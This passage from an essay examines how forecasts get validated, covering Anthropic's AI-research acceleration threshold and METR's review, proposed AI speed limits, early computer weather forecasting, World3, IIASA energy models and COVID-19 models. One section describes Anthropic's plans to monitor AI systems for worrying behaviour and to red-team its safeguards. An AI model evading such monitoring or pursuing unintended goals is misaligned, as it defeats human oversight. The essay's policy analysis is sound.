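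Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that researchers' productivity would have to rise roughly tenfold to double the pace of AI progress, but stresses that this figure is very uncertain. Progress comes partly from using more compute, so if compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve perhaps 2.5 times as fast to double the total. Software research needs both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, making the research 2.5 times as fast takes 2.5² ≈ 6 times as much labour. Cotra raises this to roughly ten because new ideas get harder to find as progress speeds up. The result depends heavily on the equal weighting. Before that last adjustment, the multiplier would be 2.5^(1/0.7) ≈ 3.7 if labour had 70 percent of the weight, and about 21 if it had 30 percent.

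Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. She concluded from the public text that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

For months, Anthropic had been close to the threshold of AI doubling the speed of its research. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's private report was less certain. It gave a central estimate just below 2 and described exceeding 2 as plausible, although Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these measurements, so the public statement made Anthropic seem more clearly below the threshold than the evidence showed.

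METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from its systems at that time was low. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not crossed the threshold. METR had disagreed with Anthropic on the subject once before, in May, when it found that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, partly because of problems with the sample size and framing of a staff survey behind it (METR, 2026).

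On 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amended prospectus for its planned share sale. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the report concerns a single system and the prospectus concerns the direction of the company's research.

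A capability forecast had now directly triggered a safety rule. But the prospectus doesn't specify which future systems Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects, or when. Nobody outside the company can test this forecast now, or grade it later unless Anthropic publishes those details.

### What Anthropic has to do

Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop training or slow down. The policy sets out plans for closer supervision, including "eyes on everything", under which Anthropic would record critical AI development activity and use AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by employees or AI systems. Anthropic also plans ambitious security research and systematic checks of whether its systems pursue the goals their developers intended. It plans for its own testers to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all its bug-bounty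 participants combined. Risk reports are to describe progress on these plans, subject to outside review.

The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, similarly reads the October prospectus to mean that Anthropic would let outside evaluators in on its own, but would slow down only along with the rest of the industry.

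These modest consequences make it easier to justify acting on an untested forecast. If Anthropic has overestimated the acceleration, it will have spent money on monitoring that would have been useful anyway. But the plans may be too weak if the forecast is right, because they would improve supervision of an accelerating process without limiting its speed.

### Limits on the pace of progress

Several proposals in late 2026 would limit the speed of AI development. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed shared limits under which a company would not go beyond a given level of pretraining loss or other measurements until it had reached a particular milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour.

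The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their systems harm others through unintended actions. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If AI progress ran at twice its old pace, developers would make three years' worth of progress in that time.

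California's SB 27, which state senator Josh Becker introduced on 7 December, goes further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, lists a cap on the share of compute that goes to AI research, minimum spending on safety, and a delay before a company may use a new system for AI research. The bill could also lead to speed limits and absolute limits on capability, which the government would adjust over time. Mowshowitz supports the bill, although a year earlier he would have been too worried about poor or overly aggressive implementation to support it. He now thinks that AI capable of improving itself could be less than a year away, and links to his article on METR's assessment as the reason.

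A speed limit on AI progress needs a scale on which equal steps mean equal progress. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no such scale exists. Suppose a company releases four systems at equal intervals, with time horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours. Progress is accelerating if measured in hours, because each step is twice as large as the last, but steady if measured in doublings. Whether the company had broken a law against acceleration would depend on which scale the law used. METR's figure of 1.9 has the same weakness, since it rests on the assumption that a point on the index is the same amount of progress in 2024 and in 2026.

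Under Lewis's argument, a regulator could still forbid a specific ability, such as completing a certain research task without human help, because that doesn't require an interval scale. But proposals to control pace need one, or at least an agreed convention.

Pretraining loss is precisely defined, and developers can predict it before a training run, so a company could know in advance whether a planned system will cross a limit. Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve in response, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Pretraining loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss alone would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. An index of benchmark scores would capture that progress, but developers can calculate it only after training the system.

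Regulators could instead track what happens inside companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their compute. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose limits on the last of these. Companies would log all their work in hours of chip time and disclose the share devoted to making systems more capable. In one example, that share falls from 66 to 20 percent, while serving customers takes 51 percent. Dean and Larsen accept that the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but argue that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to cheat.

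Hours of chip time are much easier to define than units of ability, but the plan still assumes that cutting research compute will slow progress proportionately. Better algorithms could undermine that assumption, as they undermined the 10²⁶ threshold. Auditors would also need access they don't yet have. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached any conclusion.

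### Would validation come too late?

Benchmark trends show faster progress only after the research behind it has taken place, so a rule triggered by those trends may take effect too late. Anthropic's own record supports this. In its October prospectus, the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had happened before.

METR's results show that a rule based on observation could be hard to trigger. After a year of faster progress, METR's best guess was that the rate of progress had doubled, but the 95 percent interval still ran from 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier rate. A rule that required 95 percent confidence in a doubling would therefore not have applied in November 2026.

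This is a strong case for better monitoring and access for outside evaluators, which would be worthwhile whether progress was 1.4 or 2.8 times as fast. The case for a strict speed limit is weaker because a limit would delay useful systems as well as dangerous ones and could cost companies billions of dollars.

Another problem with the argument is that validating a forecast is different from validating a measure. Nobody can test a forecast of runaway progress in 2027 before 2027, but regulators could test their measures now. They could check whether compute, loss or benchmark scores best predicted the dangerous abilities that safety testers later found in systems released in 2025 and 2026. Epoch AI did something similar for capability trends when it compared how well several curves predicted data that had not been used to fit them. Companies would have to give regulators their figures for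 such a test. Anthropic had the records that showed the weakness of the 10²⁶ threshold, and lawmakers learned of them only when the company chose to publish.

Lawmakers can also make an untested number easier to correct. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions, with the first recommendation due by 1 January 2027, less than a month after Kaplan published his figure.

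## Weather prediction and The Limits to Growth

California's officials will review the state's compute threshold once a year, while weather forecasters can check their predictions every day. Over about 70 years, that daily feedback has made computer forecasts much more accurate and given people good reason to rely on them. *The Limits to Growth*, which used a computer model of the world economy, became famous almost immediately in 1972, though nobody could check its most important prediction for decades.

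### Four forecasts in 1950

A computer weather forecast starts from the current state of the atmosphere and uses the laws of physics to calculate what happens next. The British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson tried this by hand during the First World War. Morone and Gillis write in *The History of Numerical Weather Prediction* that he spent six weeks calculating how the pressure at a single point would change over six hours, and got a completely unrealistic answer.

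In 1950, a team led by the meteorologist Jule Charney made the first computer weather forecasts on ENIAC, a US Army machine. Charney, Fjørtoft and von Neumann (1950), in *Numerical Integration of the Barotropic Vorticity Equation*, treated the atmosphere as a single layer. They predicted the height at which air pressure falls to 500 millibars, about half its value at sea level. A map of this height, which is usually around 5.5 km, shows where the large weather systems are and how the wind blows around them. Their grid points were roughly 500 to 700 km apart, and each 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours to compute.

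The four forecasts started from dates in January and February 1949, so the team already had the outcomes. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) calls them hindcasts and dates the first real-time computer forecasts to 1954, in Stockholm.

Charney and his colleagues called their own first forecast "uniformly poor" because it moved a storm over the United States much too slowly and distorted its shape. They thought the second had several good features and the third was better still. The fourth was hard to judge because there were almost no observations from the Atlantic. They also looked for a pattern in the errors and found a specific problem to fix, which was that 16 of 20 troughs (elongated areas of low pressure) had moved too slowly in the computer.

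### Scoring a forecast against no change

Lynch (2008), in *The ENIAC Forecasts*, recreated the four forecasts and compared them with persistence, the prediction that tomorrow's map will look the same as today's. Persistence takes no effort, so a forecast that can't beat it isn't worth computing. A skill score measures the improvement:

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast / error of the baseline)

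A perfect forecast scores 1, one that only matches the baseline scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. The baseline here is persistence, which assumes no change. In the first case, the computer's typical error was 113 metres and persistence's was 95, for a skill of 1 − 113/95 ≈ −0.19. In the second, the errors were 99 and 115 metres, for a skill of 1 − 99/115 ≈ 0.14. The other two forecasts scored slightly below zero, so persistence beat the most powerful computer available in three of the four cases.

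Lynch also used a second measure, the S1 score, which assesses forecasts of how steeply pressure changes from place to place. Lower scores are better. The computer forecasts scored 61, 46, 46 and 39, while persistence scored 62, 63, 58 and 50, so the computer did better in all four cases, though only just in the first. The two measures give different results partly because the computer's heights were often too high or too low across the whole map. Such an error adds many metres to the first measure but barely affects the slopes, which largely determine the wind. In Parker's terms, the forecasts were more adequate for predicting wind than for predicting height.

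Four hindcasts with mixed scores are a weak basis for trusting a forecast. But Lynch quotes one of Charney's collaborators as saying that meteorologists accepted the *idea* of numerical prediction almost immediately. That was reasonable, since they only had to believe the method was worth developing.

### Three years of disappointing forecasts

The US Weather Bureau, Air Force and Navy set up a joint forecasting unit in July 1954, and it issued its first operational forecast on 6 May 1955. The unit's first model, which one of its veterans later called "the most sophisticated model of the time", divided the atmosphere into three levels. NCEP's *Our History*, an account by the unit's present-day successor, calls the results "very disappointing and not usable by forecasters". The unit tried a two-level model, which also failed, and then went back to a one-level model.

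*The Development and Success of NCEP's Global Forecast System* (White, Yang and Tallapragada, 2018) reports that even the one-level model produced no useful forecasts at first, but it was simple enough for the staff to find out why. The staff improved the calculation and had the computer, instead of a person, prepare the starting map, and by 1958 the forecasts were useful.

The unit's own statistics were somewhat more favorable than these histories. After almost a year, it judged its 500-millibar forecasts to be about as good as the best human ones, and its forecasts near the ground to be worse. From the beginning, the unit could compare its forecasts with human forecasts of the same weather.

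In weather prediction, too, funding came before validation. Three agencies paid for a computer and its staff because early research was promising. But human forecasters kept issuing their own predictions, so the public didn't have to depend on the computer while its forecasts were failing.

Britain followed this order less closely. John Mason, who headed the Met Office, recalled in his memoir that he launched routine computer forecasts in November 1965 against the advice of senior colleagues who wanted a longer trial. He invited the press and television. "Fortunately the first forecast was excellent," he wrote, in a passage quoted in All Our Yesterdays' *november 2 1965 the met office starts twice daily weather forecasts* (2025). One good forecast was good publicity but very little evidence of reliability. If the next fifty had been bad, however, the public would have known within weeks.

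### Seventy years of keeping score

American S1 scores go back to 1947, according to *The National Meteorological Center's historical 36- (30-) hour S1 score record* (Hirano, 1992). Forecasters were therefore measuring their errors before computers made forecasts, so nobody could have chosen the measure to favor computer forecasts.

Forecasters regarded a chart with an S1 score of 70 as worthless and one with a score of 20 as virtually perfect. Shuman (1977), in *Numerical Weather Prediction*, converts this into a percentage:

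skill = 2 × (70 − S1)

On this scale, the skill of 36-hour forecasts over North America rose from about 30 to about 60 percent in the first 20 years of computer forecasting, as S1 fell from about 55 to about 40. The zero point is generous, since persistence had S1 scores between 50 and 63 in Lynch's four cases, equivalent to 14 to 40 percent skill. However, those were 24-hour forecasts, and persistence does worse over longer periods.

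The assumed limit on how good a forecast could be also turned out to be wrong. Experts who drew maps by hand from the same observations differed from one another by about 20 points, so 20 seemed to be the best possible score. White and colleagues report that 36-hour forecasts now score better than 20, because computers also draw more precise maps of the current weather.

Bauer and colleagues report that, for forecasts of 3 to 10 days, useful lead time has grown by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. They attribute much of this gain to better use of satellite data, better treatment of processes too small for the grid, such as clouds, and the use of ensembles. In an ensemble, a centre runs many forecasts from slightly different starting points. If it rains in 14 of 20 runs, the chance of rain is roughly 70 percent, and forecasters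 can check the calibration of these probabilities the way Brier did.

Daily scoring also showed where people should not rely on the computer, which they would have missed if they had judged all computer forecasts by a single reputation. Forecasts of heavy rainfall improved sharply around 1960 and then hardly at all for 15 years, even though forecasts of pressure and wind kept improving.

A weather centre can test a new model against its current one before switching. Shuman describes a plan to run three candidates on the same cases, choose one, and then test it extensively against the model in use, which it had to outperform before anyone relied on it.

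### Testing the machine-learned models

Weather centres applied the same kind of test when machine-learned models appeared. These models learn from decades of reconstructed past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another, rather than solving the equations of physics, and they need far less computing to produce a forecast.

In *The rise of data-driven weather forecasting* (2023), the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) compared the data-driven model Pangu-Weather with its own physics-based system. Both started from the same estimate of the current weather, so neither had the advantage of better starting data. ECMWF checked the forecasts against its later weather maps and readings from weather stations. Overall accuracy was comparable, including for extreme events, but Pangu-Weather's forecasts were too smooth, drifted further from reality over time,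 and predicted the strength of tropical cyclones poorly.

Smoothing a forecast can lower its average error while making it worse at predicting extremes. Suppose a storm will bring winds of 30 metres per second to one of two towns, with equal probability, and none to the other. A forecaster who picks a town is exactly right half the time and otherwise has a squared error of 30² + 30² = 1,800, for an average of 900. A forecaster who predicts 15 for both towns always has a squared error of 15² + 15² = 450. The second forecaster has half the average error but never predicts the storm. Separate checks on extremes and cyclones are meant to catch this problem.

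ECMWF put its own machine-learned model, AIFS, into operation on 25 February 2025. ECMWF (2025) reported gains of up to 20 percent over physics-based models on many measures, including cyclone tracks, and kept its physics-based system running alongside. *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) describes constraints, added before the launch, that keep the output physically consistent and greatly improved the rain forecasts.

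An ensemble version, which produces 51 forecasts at a time, followed in July. ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* reports improvements of up to 25 percent over the physics-based ensemble, but also worse temperature forecasts high in the atmosphere. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026) reports that AIFS has errors 5 to 15 percent lower than the physics-based system for most variables.

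Germany's weather service made a similar comparison for its own learned model, using a year of forecasts and giving both systems the same starting data. *AICON* (2026) notes that the learned model's lead is much larger when measured against the service's own map of the atmosphere than against direct observations. The service also produced about six months of the forecasts after the fact. These are reasons to be careful about the exact percentages, but they don't cast much doubt on the decision to adopt the models, because the old systems are still running and comparing against them would quickly expose a bad model.

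### The world as stocks and flows

*The Limits to Growth*, by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens (1972), had a much larger subject, using a model called World3 to explore what would happen to population and industry until 2100. The Club of Rome, a group of industrialists, scientists and officials, had commissioned the study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

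World3 consists mainly of stocks, which are quantities that build up or run down, and the flows that change them. The main stocks are population, industrial capital, farmland, non-renewable resources and pollution. At each step, the computer calculates

new stock = old stock + inflow − outflow

Some feedback loops make a stock grow faster as it gets larger. More people have more children, and more factories produce more of the goods needed to build factories. Other loops hold growth back, as when pollution and hunger raise the death rate. Many of the effects take a long time to appear, so growth can continue past the level the world can support.

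A simplified example shows how the model's economy can collapse. Suppose industrial capital produces a third of its value in goods each year, 30 percent of those goods go into new capital, and 7 percent of capital wears out. Capital then grows by 10 − 7 = 3 percent a year. As the best ores run out, mining takes up more of the capital. Once mining takes 40 percent, only 60 percent is left to produce goods, so new investment falls from 10 to 6 percent of capital. Capital now shrinks by 1 percent a year, and the machinery for farming and health care shrinks with it.

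In the book's "standard run", which assumed no major change in how the world worked, industry and population collapsed in this way during the 21st century. The run started with enough resources to last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. But if use grows by 4 percent a year, the supply lasts only

ln(1 + 0.04 × 250) / 0.04 ≈ 60 years

Doubling the resources extends this to about 76 years. When the authors doubled them in World3, the model still produced a collapse, this time mainly from pollution. The book's strongest argument was that its conclusion didn't depend on knowing how much copper or oil was in the ground.

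### A famous computer

The Club of Rome presented *The Limits to Growth* in Washington in March 1972, and it sold millions of copies in some thirty languages. After seeing a draft, Sicco Mansholt, a vice-president of the European Commission, urged the Commission's president to rethink Europe's commitment to economic growth.

Warnings about population and resources went back at least to Thomas Malthus in 1798, but the use of a computer was new. Three economists who reviewed The Limits to Growth for the New York Times complained that its computer technology and jargon gave arbitrary conclusions "the ring of science". Christopher Freeman, one of the book's critics at the University of Sussex, called the problem "computer fetishism", by which he meant treating a model as more valid than the assumptions people put into it.

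The computer was useful because nobody can follow so many delayed feedbacks in their head. But it could only calculate what the assumptions implied, and most readers had no way to examine those assumptions. The full technical documentation did not come out until 1974, two years after the book.

### What the critics found

Freeman and his colleagues at Sussex published their critique, *Models of Doom*, in 1973. They reran the model with steady technical progress in areas where the MIT team had left it out, such as finding and recycling resources and controlling pollution. Enough progress each year could postpone the collapse indefinitely.

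By the formula above, the 250-year supply lasts 60 years if resource use grows 4 percent a year. It lasts 90 years if better technology cuts that growth to 2 percent, and the full 250 if technology stops the growth altogether. World3 was very sensitive to the rate of technological progress and insensitive to the size of the stock. But the 1972 runs mostly treated technology as a set of one-off improvements.

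The MIT team could fairly reply that technological progress takes resources and time, and that assuming it will always keep pace with growth also presupposes the answer. But *The Limits to Growth* had not told readers how much its results depended on the assumed rate of progress. Cotra's biological anchors forecast was similarly sensitive to the rate of progress it assumed.

The economist William Nordhaus attacked the approach in *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data* (1973), a critique of World2, the earlier and simpler model by the MIT engineer Jay Forrester that World3 was based on. Nordhaus objected that Forrester had not drawn the model's relationships from actual data, that it had no prices to encourage people to save scarce materials, and that it made birth rates rise with income, although richer countries had lower birth rates. Not all of this applies to World3, which treated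 population in more detail. The lack of prices and the weak link to data were more serious problems for both models.

The World3 team answered that the model showed the general behaviour of the system, such as growth followed by collapse, rather than what would happen in a given year. The Limits to Growth had already said so and had left the vertical scales off its graphs for that reason. This is a fair reply to anyone who read an exact date off a curve. But the book also made a forecast when it described a sudden decline within a hundred years as "the most probable result" if growth continued unchanged. The missing scales also make its curves very hard to score against what happened.

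### Thirty and fifty years of data

Graham Turner, of Australia's national science agency, compared World3 with data for 1970 to 2000 in *A Comparison of The Limits to Growth with 30 Years of Reality* (2008). He found that the world had followed the book's standard run more closely than two of its other scenarios, one with very rapid technical progress and one in which people deliberately stopped growth. His comparison at least corrected a popular belief that the book had predicted disaster before 2000 and been proved wrong.

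Gaya Herrington repeated the exercise with newer data in *Update to Limits to Growth* (2021), using a version of the model that its authors had recalibrated in the early 2000s. The two best matches were now a scenario with twice the resources, which ends in collapse, and the rapid-technology scenario, which ends in a milder decline.

Those two scenarios lead to very different worlds, but they had not yet diverged enough for the data to clearly separate them. Both comparisons cover the decades in which World3 mostly predicts growth. A forecaster in 1972 who simply extended existing trends would also have predicted growth, so a useful test would compare World3 with that forecast rather than rank its scenarios against each other. World3's distinctive prediction is the downturn, which can be tested only with data from the decades in which it is predicted to happen.

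Even then, the test may be unclear. If growth continues because governments heeded the warning and changed course, the model won't have been wrong. Epidemic forecasters faced the same problem within weeks in 2020.

### Energy models that returned their inputs

World3's critics worried that a complicated model could hide simple assumptions. A decade later, Bill Keepin and Brian Wynne found a clear case of this in the work of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research centre near Vienna. IIASA's study *Energy in a Finite World* (1981) had used linked computer models to project the world's energy supply to 2030, with a large role for nuclear power.

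In *Technical Analysis of IIASA Energy Scenarios* (1984), Keepin and Wynne showed that the projections came almost directly from the analysts' inputs. The supply model calculated the cheapest mix of fuels within limits that the analysts had set on how fast each source could grow. Suppose the world needs 100 units of energy. Nuclear power is cheapest but can supply at most 30 units, coal is next and can supply at most 40, and gas covers the rest. The model's output will be 30 units of nuclear power, 40 of coal and 30 of gas. The analyst chose the first two numbers and can get the third by subtraction.

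The results were also fragile. If nuclear power costs slightly less than coal, the model uses as much nuclear power as the limits allow. If a small revision makes nuclear power slightly more expensive, the model uses coal first and may need much less nuclear power. Keepin and Wynne found that minor changes to the inputs could transform the projections this way, although the study had presented its findings as robust.

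A model like this can still be useful for checking that a set of assumptions is consistent, for instance that the fuels add up to the demand, but it can't provide evidence for the assumptions. Keepin and Wynne's finding also suggests that anyone with the code can test such a model without waiting for 2030, by changing each input slightly and seeing whether the output stays the same, mirrors the change or jumps.

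### Why weather was different

Weather forecasters' big advantage was how often they could find out that they were wrong. Physics alone was not enough, since Richardson had used it too and his forecast was useless. By mid-1955 the American unit was issuing forecasts twice a day, so it could compare a prediction with the outcome over 700 times a year. World3's main prediction can be checked only once a century. METR's time-horizon trend falls in between, with a few new data points a year. Forecasters of AGI have had no outcomes to check their predictions against.

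The height of the 500-millibar level, a target of weather forecasts, also means the same thing now as it did in 1950, and balloons measure it independently of the forecast. AI benchmarks stop being useful within a few years, so a forecaster who predicts a score on an old one may never get a clear result.

Weather forecasts were also compared with persistence (a forecast of no change), human forecasters, other countries' centres and the previous year's model. AI forecasters could do the same quite easily. METR's trend of a doubling every seven months predicted 1.3 doublings in the nine months after publication, and the actual number was about 2.6. A forecast of no change would have missed by 2.6 doublings and the trend missed by 1.3, so the trend's skill relative to no change was about 0.5. AI 2027 had assumed a doubling every 4.5 months, which gives 2.0 doublings and an error of 0.6. Relative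 to that forecast, the skill of METR's trend was about −1.2. Nine months is far too short to show which method is better, but a few years of such scores would start to show it.

When forecasts aren't scored regularly, modellers tend to add detail because a more detailed model looks more realistic. The American unit started with the most sophisticated model it could find, saw its forecasts fail, and then succeeded with a much simpler one. The builders of World3 and of IIASA's energy models had no comparable way to learn whether extra detail made their forecasts better or worse.

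## Epidemic models in the spring of 2020

Data on World3's main prediction took decades to arrive. In March 2020, forecasts of COVID-19 deaths began to influence governments within days, and within weeks anyone could compare some of them with actual deaths. From April, forecasters in the United States also had a common system for submitting predictions every week and scoring them.

### Half a million deaths if nobody responded

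On 16 March 2020, a team at Imperial College London published *Report 9*, which estimated how many people COVID-19 would kill in Great Britain and the US. Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues adapted an older simulation for planning against influenza pandemics. The program creates an artificial population, uses census data to put people in households, assigns them to schools and workplaces, and simulates who infects whom.

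Ferguson and colleagues assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others (the R0) and that 0.9 percent of infected people would die. They estimated that with no response to the virus, 81 percent of people would catch it, and about 510,000 would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the US. They called this scenario unlikely because people would probably change their behaviour even without government orders.

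A rough calculation nearly reproduces the British figure. Great Britain has about 65 million people, so

65 million × 0.81 × 0.009 ≈ 470,000 deaths

The headline number therefore came mostly from the fatality rate and the share of people infected, while the simulated households and schools mattered more for comparing policies. The ranges below cover values of R0 from 2.0 to 2.6 and different points at which the government would impose distancing and closures.

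| Policy in Great Britain | Deaths over two years |
|---|---|
| No response | 410,000 to 550,000 |
| Home isolation, household quarantine and distancing by everyone | 44,000 to 120,000 |
| The same, plus closing schools and universities | 5,600 to 48,000 |

The death toll varies by only about a third across these values of R0 if there is no response, because the virus infects most people at any of them. It varies more than eightfold with all the measures in place, because the epidemic is then close to the threshold between growing and shrinking, where small differences in R0 compound. The fatality rate was less certain than R0, with a 95 percent interval of 0.4 to 1.4 percent. Scaling the 510,000 deaths in proportion gives a range of about 230,000 to 790,000.

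But the report's main advice didn't depend on a precise number. Ferguson and colleagues found that "mitigation", which slows the virus without stopping it, might halve the number of deaths but would still leave peak demand for intensive care at eight times what hospitals could supply. Even if they had overestimated demand fivefold, hospitals would have been overwhelmed. In Parker's terms, the model was probably adequate for giving that warning, but it was not adequate for deciding whether a lockdown would do more good than harm, because Ferguson and colleagues did not consider the economic or ethical implications.

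### The report's part in the lockdown

The British government ordered a national lockdown a week later, on 23 March. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Shutting schools increases Covid-19 deaths, study finds*, the government's scientific advisory committee, SAGE, used Report 9 to initiate the lockdown. The University of Cambridge more cautiously describes the model as "cited as one of the main reasons" for it. The government's page for the paper, *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, says the modelling "has informed policymaking", but this repeats the report's summary almost word for word.

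These accounts make it very likely that officials relied on the report, but they don't show what the government would have done without it. Ferguson and colleagues wrote that they had ruled out mitigation only "in the last few days", after experience in Italy and the UK had doubled the estimate of how many patients would need intensive care. Advisers who saw those hospital figures might have reached the same conclusion with a much simpler model.

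### Why the outcome can't settle it

Britain's death toll over the following months was a small fraction of 510,000. Supporters of the lockdown could say that it had prevented the other deaths, and critics could say that the projection had been far too high. A low toll fits both explanations, so it can't show which is right. The toll could have tested the projection directly only if nobody had responded to the virus.

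Social scientists use the term "reflexivity" for a forecast's effect on the outcome it predicts. A warning is self-defeating if it leads people to prevent what it predicts, and it becomes harder to check as its influence grows. Such a warning can still be useful, but forecasters can't claim it was accurate just because people acted on it.

Researchers can still test parts of the model, such as the fatality rate and its predictions for the policies that governments did adopt. They can also check whether the program produces the numbers in the report.

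### Rerunning the simulation

The Imperial team did not release its code immediately. Some software engineers called the code "horrible" and "a buggy mess", according to Nature's *Critiqued coronavirus simulation gets thumbs up from code-checking efforts* (2020). In May, Stephen Eglen of the University of Cambridge reran the code for CODECHECK (2020), a service that tests whether other people can reproduce published computations. Most of his numbers were within 5 percent of the report's, but he did not review the epidemiology, so his check did not show whether the model's assumptions were good.

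Rice, Wynne and colleagues also ran the code independently, with the data available in March, for *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* (2020). The University of Edinburgh, where the study was done, announced that the results confirmed the original predictions were "accurate". That is too generous, at least for the predictions about suppression, which aims to make the epidemic shrink.

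In *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code*, Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021) tested two of the report's suppression scenarios. With advice from the Imperial team, they narrowed the code's 940 input parameters to the 19 that mattered most, gave each a plausible range, and ran the simulation 3,000 times per scenario. Three parameters explained about half of the variation in deaths in one scenario and two-thirds in the other: how well social distancing worked, how long people took to start isolating, and how long an infected person took to become infectious.

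The relative uncertainty in the predicted deaths was two to three times the average relative uncertainty in the inputs. For the first scenario, Report 9 gave a single figure of 8,700 deaths. The new runs averaged almost twice that, and a few predicted five or six times the report's figure. Actual British deaths were higher than this scenario predicted. The second scenario, which used the report's most pessimistic settings, came closer, but the simulated epidemic started too slowly in both. Edeling and colleagues concluded that the real epidemic must have begun earlier than Report 9 assumed, and cited the same finding by Rice and colleagues.

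This is good evidence against relying on the report's exact figures for suppression. It is much less relevant to the 510,000 figure, because two of the three dominant parameters describe responses to the virus, and the scenario behind that figure included none.

### A curve fitted to other places' deaths

The other influential model came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre in Seattle. It began producing forecasts on 25 March. According to Schroeder (2021), in *How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions*, Deborah Birx cited it at a White House briefing four days later, and it quickly became one of the most widely used models in the country.

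IHME took the curve of deaths in places that the virus had hit earlier, such as Wuhan and parts of Italy, and fitted similar curves to each US state, without simulating infections. Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell (2020), in *Caution Warranted*, called this "a statistical model with no epidemiologic basis". Few places had been through a whole wave yet. The most complete curve came from China's Hubei province, where the death counts were suspect and the restrictions were stricter than elsewhere.

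The forecasts looked precise. Nautilus' *Be Wary of a Model That Shows a Decline in COVID-19 Deaths* (2020) reported that the model predicted 2,271 deaths on 15 April and 81,114 by August. Jewell and colleagues noted that the model's estimate of deaths in New York had jumped from 10,243 to 15,546 in three days. The new estimate was within the earlier range of 5,167 to 26,444, so the range had been a better guide than the central estimate.

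Even the ranges failed for predictions one day ahead. Marchant, Samia and colleagues (2020), in *Learning as We Go*, compared each state's reported deaths with IHME's 95 percent interval from the day before. About 5 percent of states should have fallen outside it, but 73, 67, 76 and 51 percent did on the four days from 30 March to 2 April. Late reporting makes daily counts erratic, which probably explains some of the misses, but an interval for reported deaths has to allow for late reports.

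IHME then revised the model, and during April its next-day intervals contained the reported deaths in 74 to 100 percent of states. But the intervals had become much wider, and the central predictions had not improved. After a major revision on 2 May made the intervals narrower again, they contained the reported deaths in only 45 percent of states.

Other early models were also inaccurate. *A Case Study in Model Failure?* (2020) compared four models, including IHME's, on daily deaths in New York State and found that only 10.2 percent of predictions were within 10 percent of the actual number.

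Schroeder defends IHME against a different criticism. In early April, the model estimated about 60,000 US deaths in the first wave, but 107,000 people had died by the end of May. He argues that 60,000 was a conditional projection, because the heading on IHME's website said it assumed "full social distancing" through May. The country didn't do that, so the higher death toll can't prove the projection wrong. He also thinks the White House misused the model by citing it to support much weaker measures. However, IHME's director had said, "We were willing to make a forecast."

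Schroeder is right about the two-month total, but his defence doesn't cover the next-day predictions. Ferguson and colleagues put the delay between new restrictions and their effect on hospital cases at two to three weeks, so failing to distance in late April can't explain errors in predicting deaths for 31 March. Early IHME projections were also of limited use for choosing a policy because they covered only one, while Report 9 let officials compare several.

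### One format and one score

In early April 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Each week, teams used the same format to submit predictions of reported deaths, mostly for one to four weeks ahead. By May 2022, the Hub had collected over 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

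A team gave 23 quantiles for each prediction, meaning the numbers of deaths that it thought the outcome had a 1 percent chance of falling below, a 2.5 percent chance, and so on up to 99 percent. Pairs of quantiles form intervals, which Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain how to score:

interval score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome misses the interval

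Here α is the probability left outside the interval, so it is 0.5 for a 50 percent interval and 0.05 for a 95 percent one. Lower scores are better. Suppose a team gives a 50 percent interval of 40 to 60 deaths, and 30 people die. The width is 20 and the outcome misses by 10, so the score is

20 + (2/0.5) × 10 = 60

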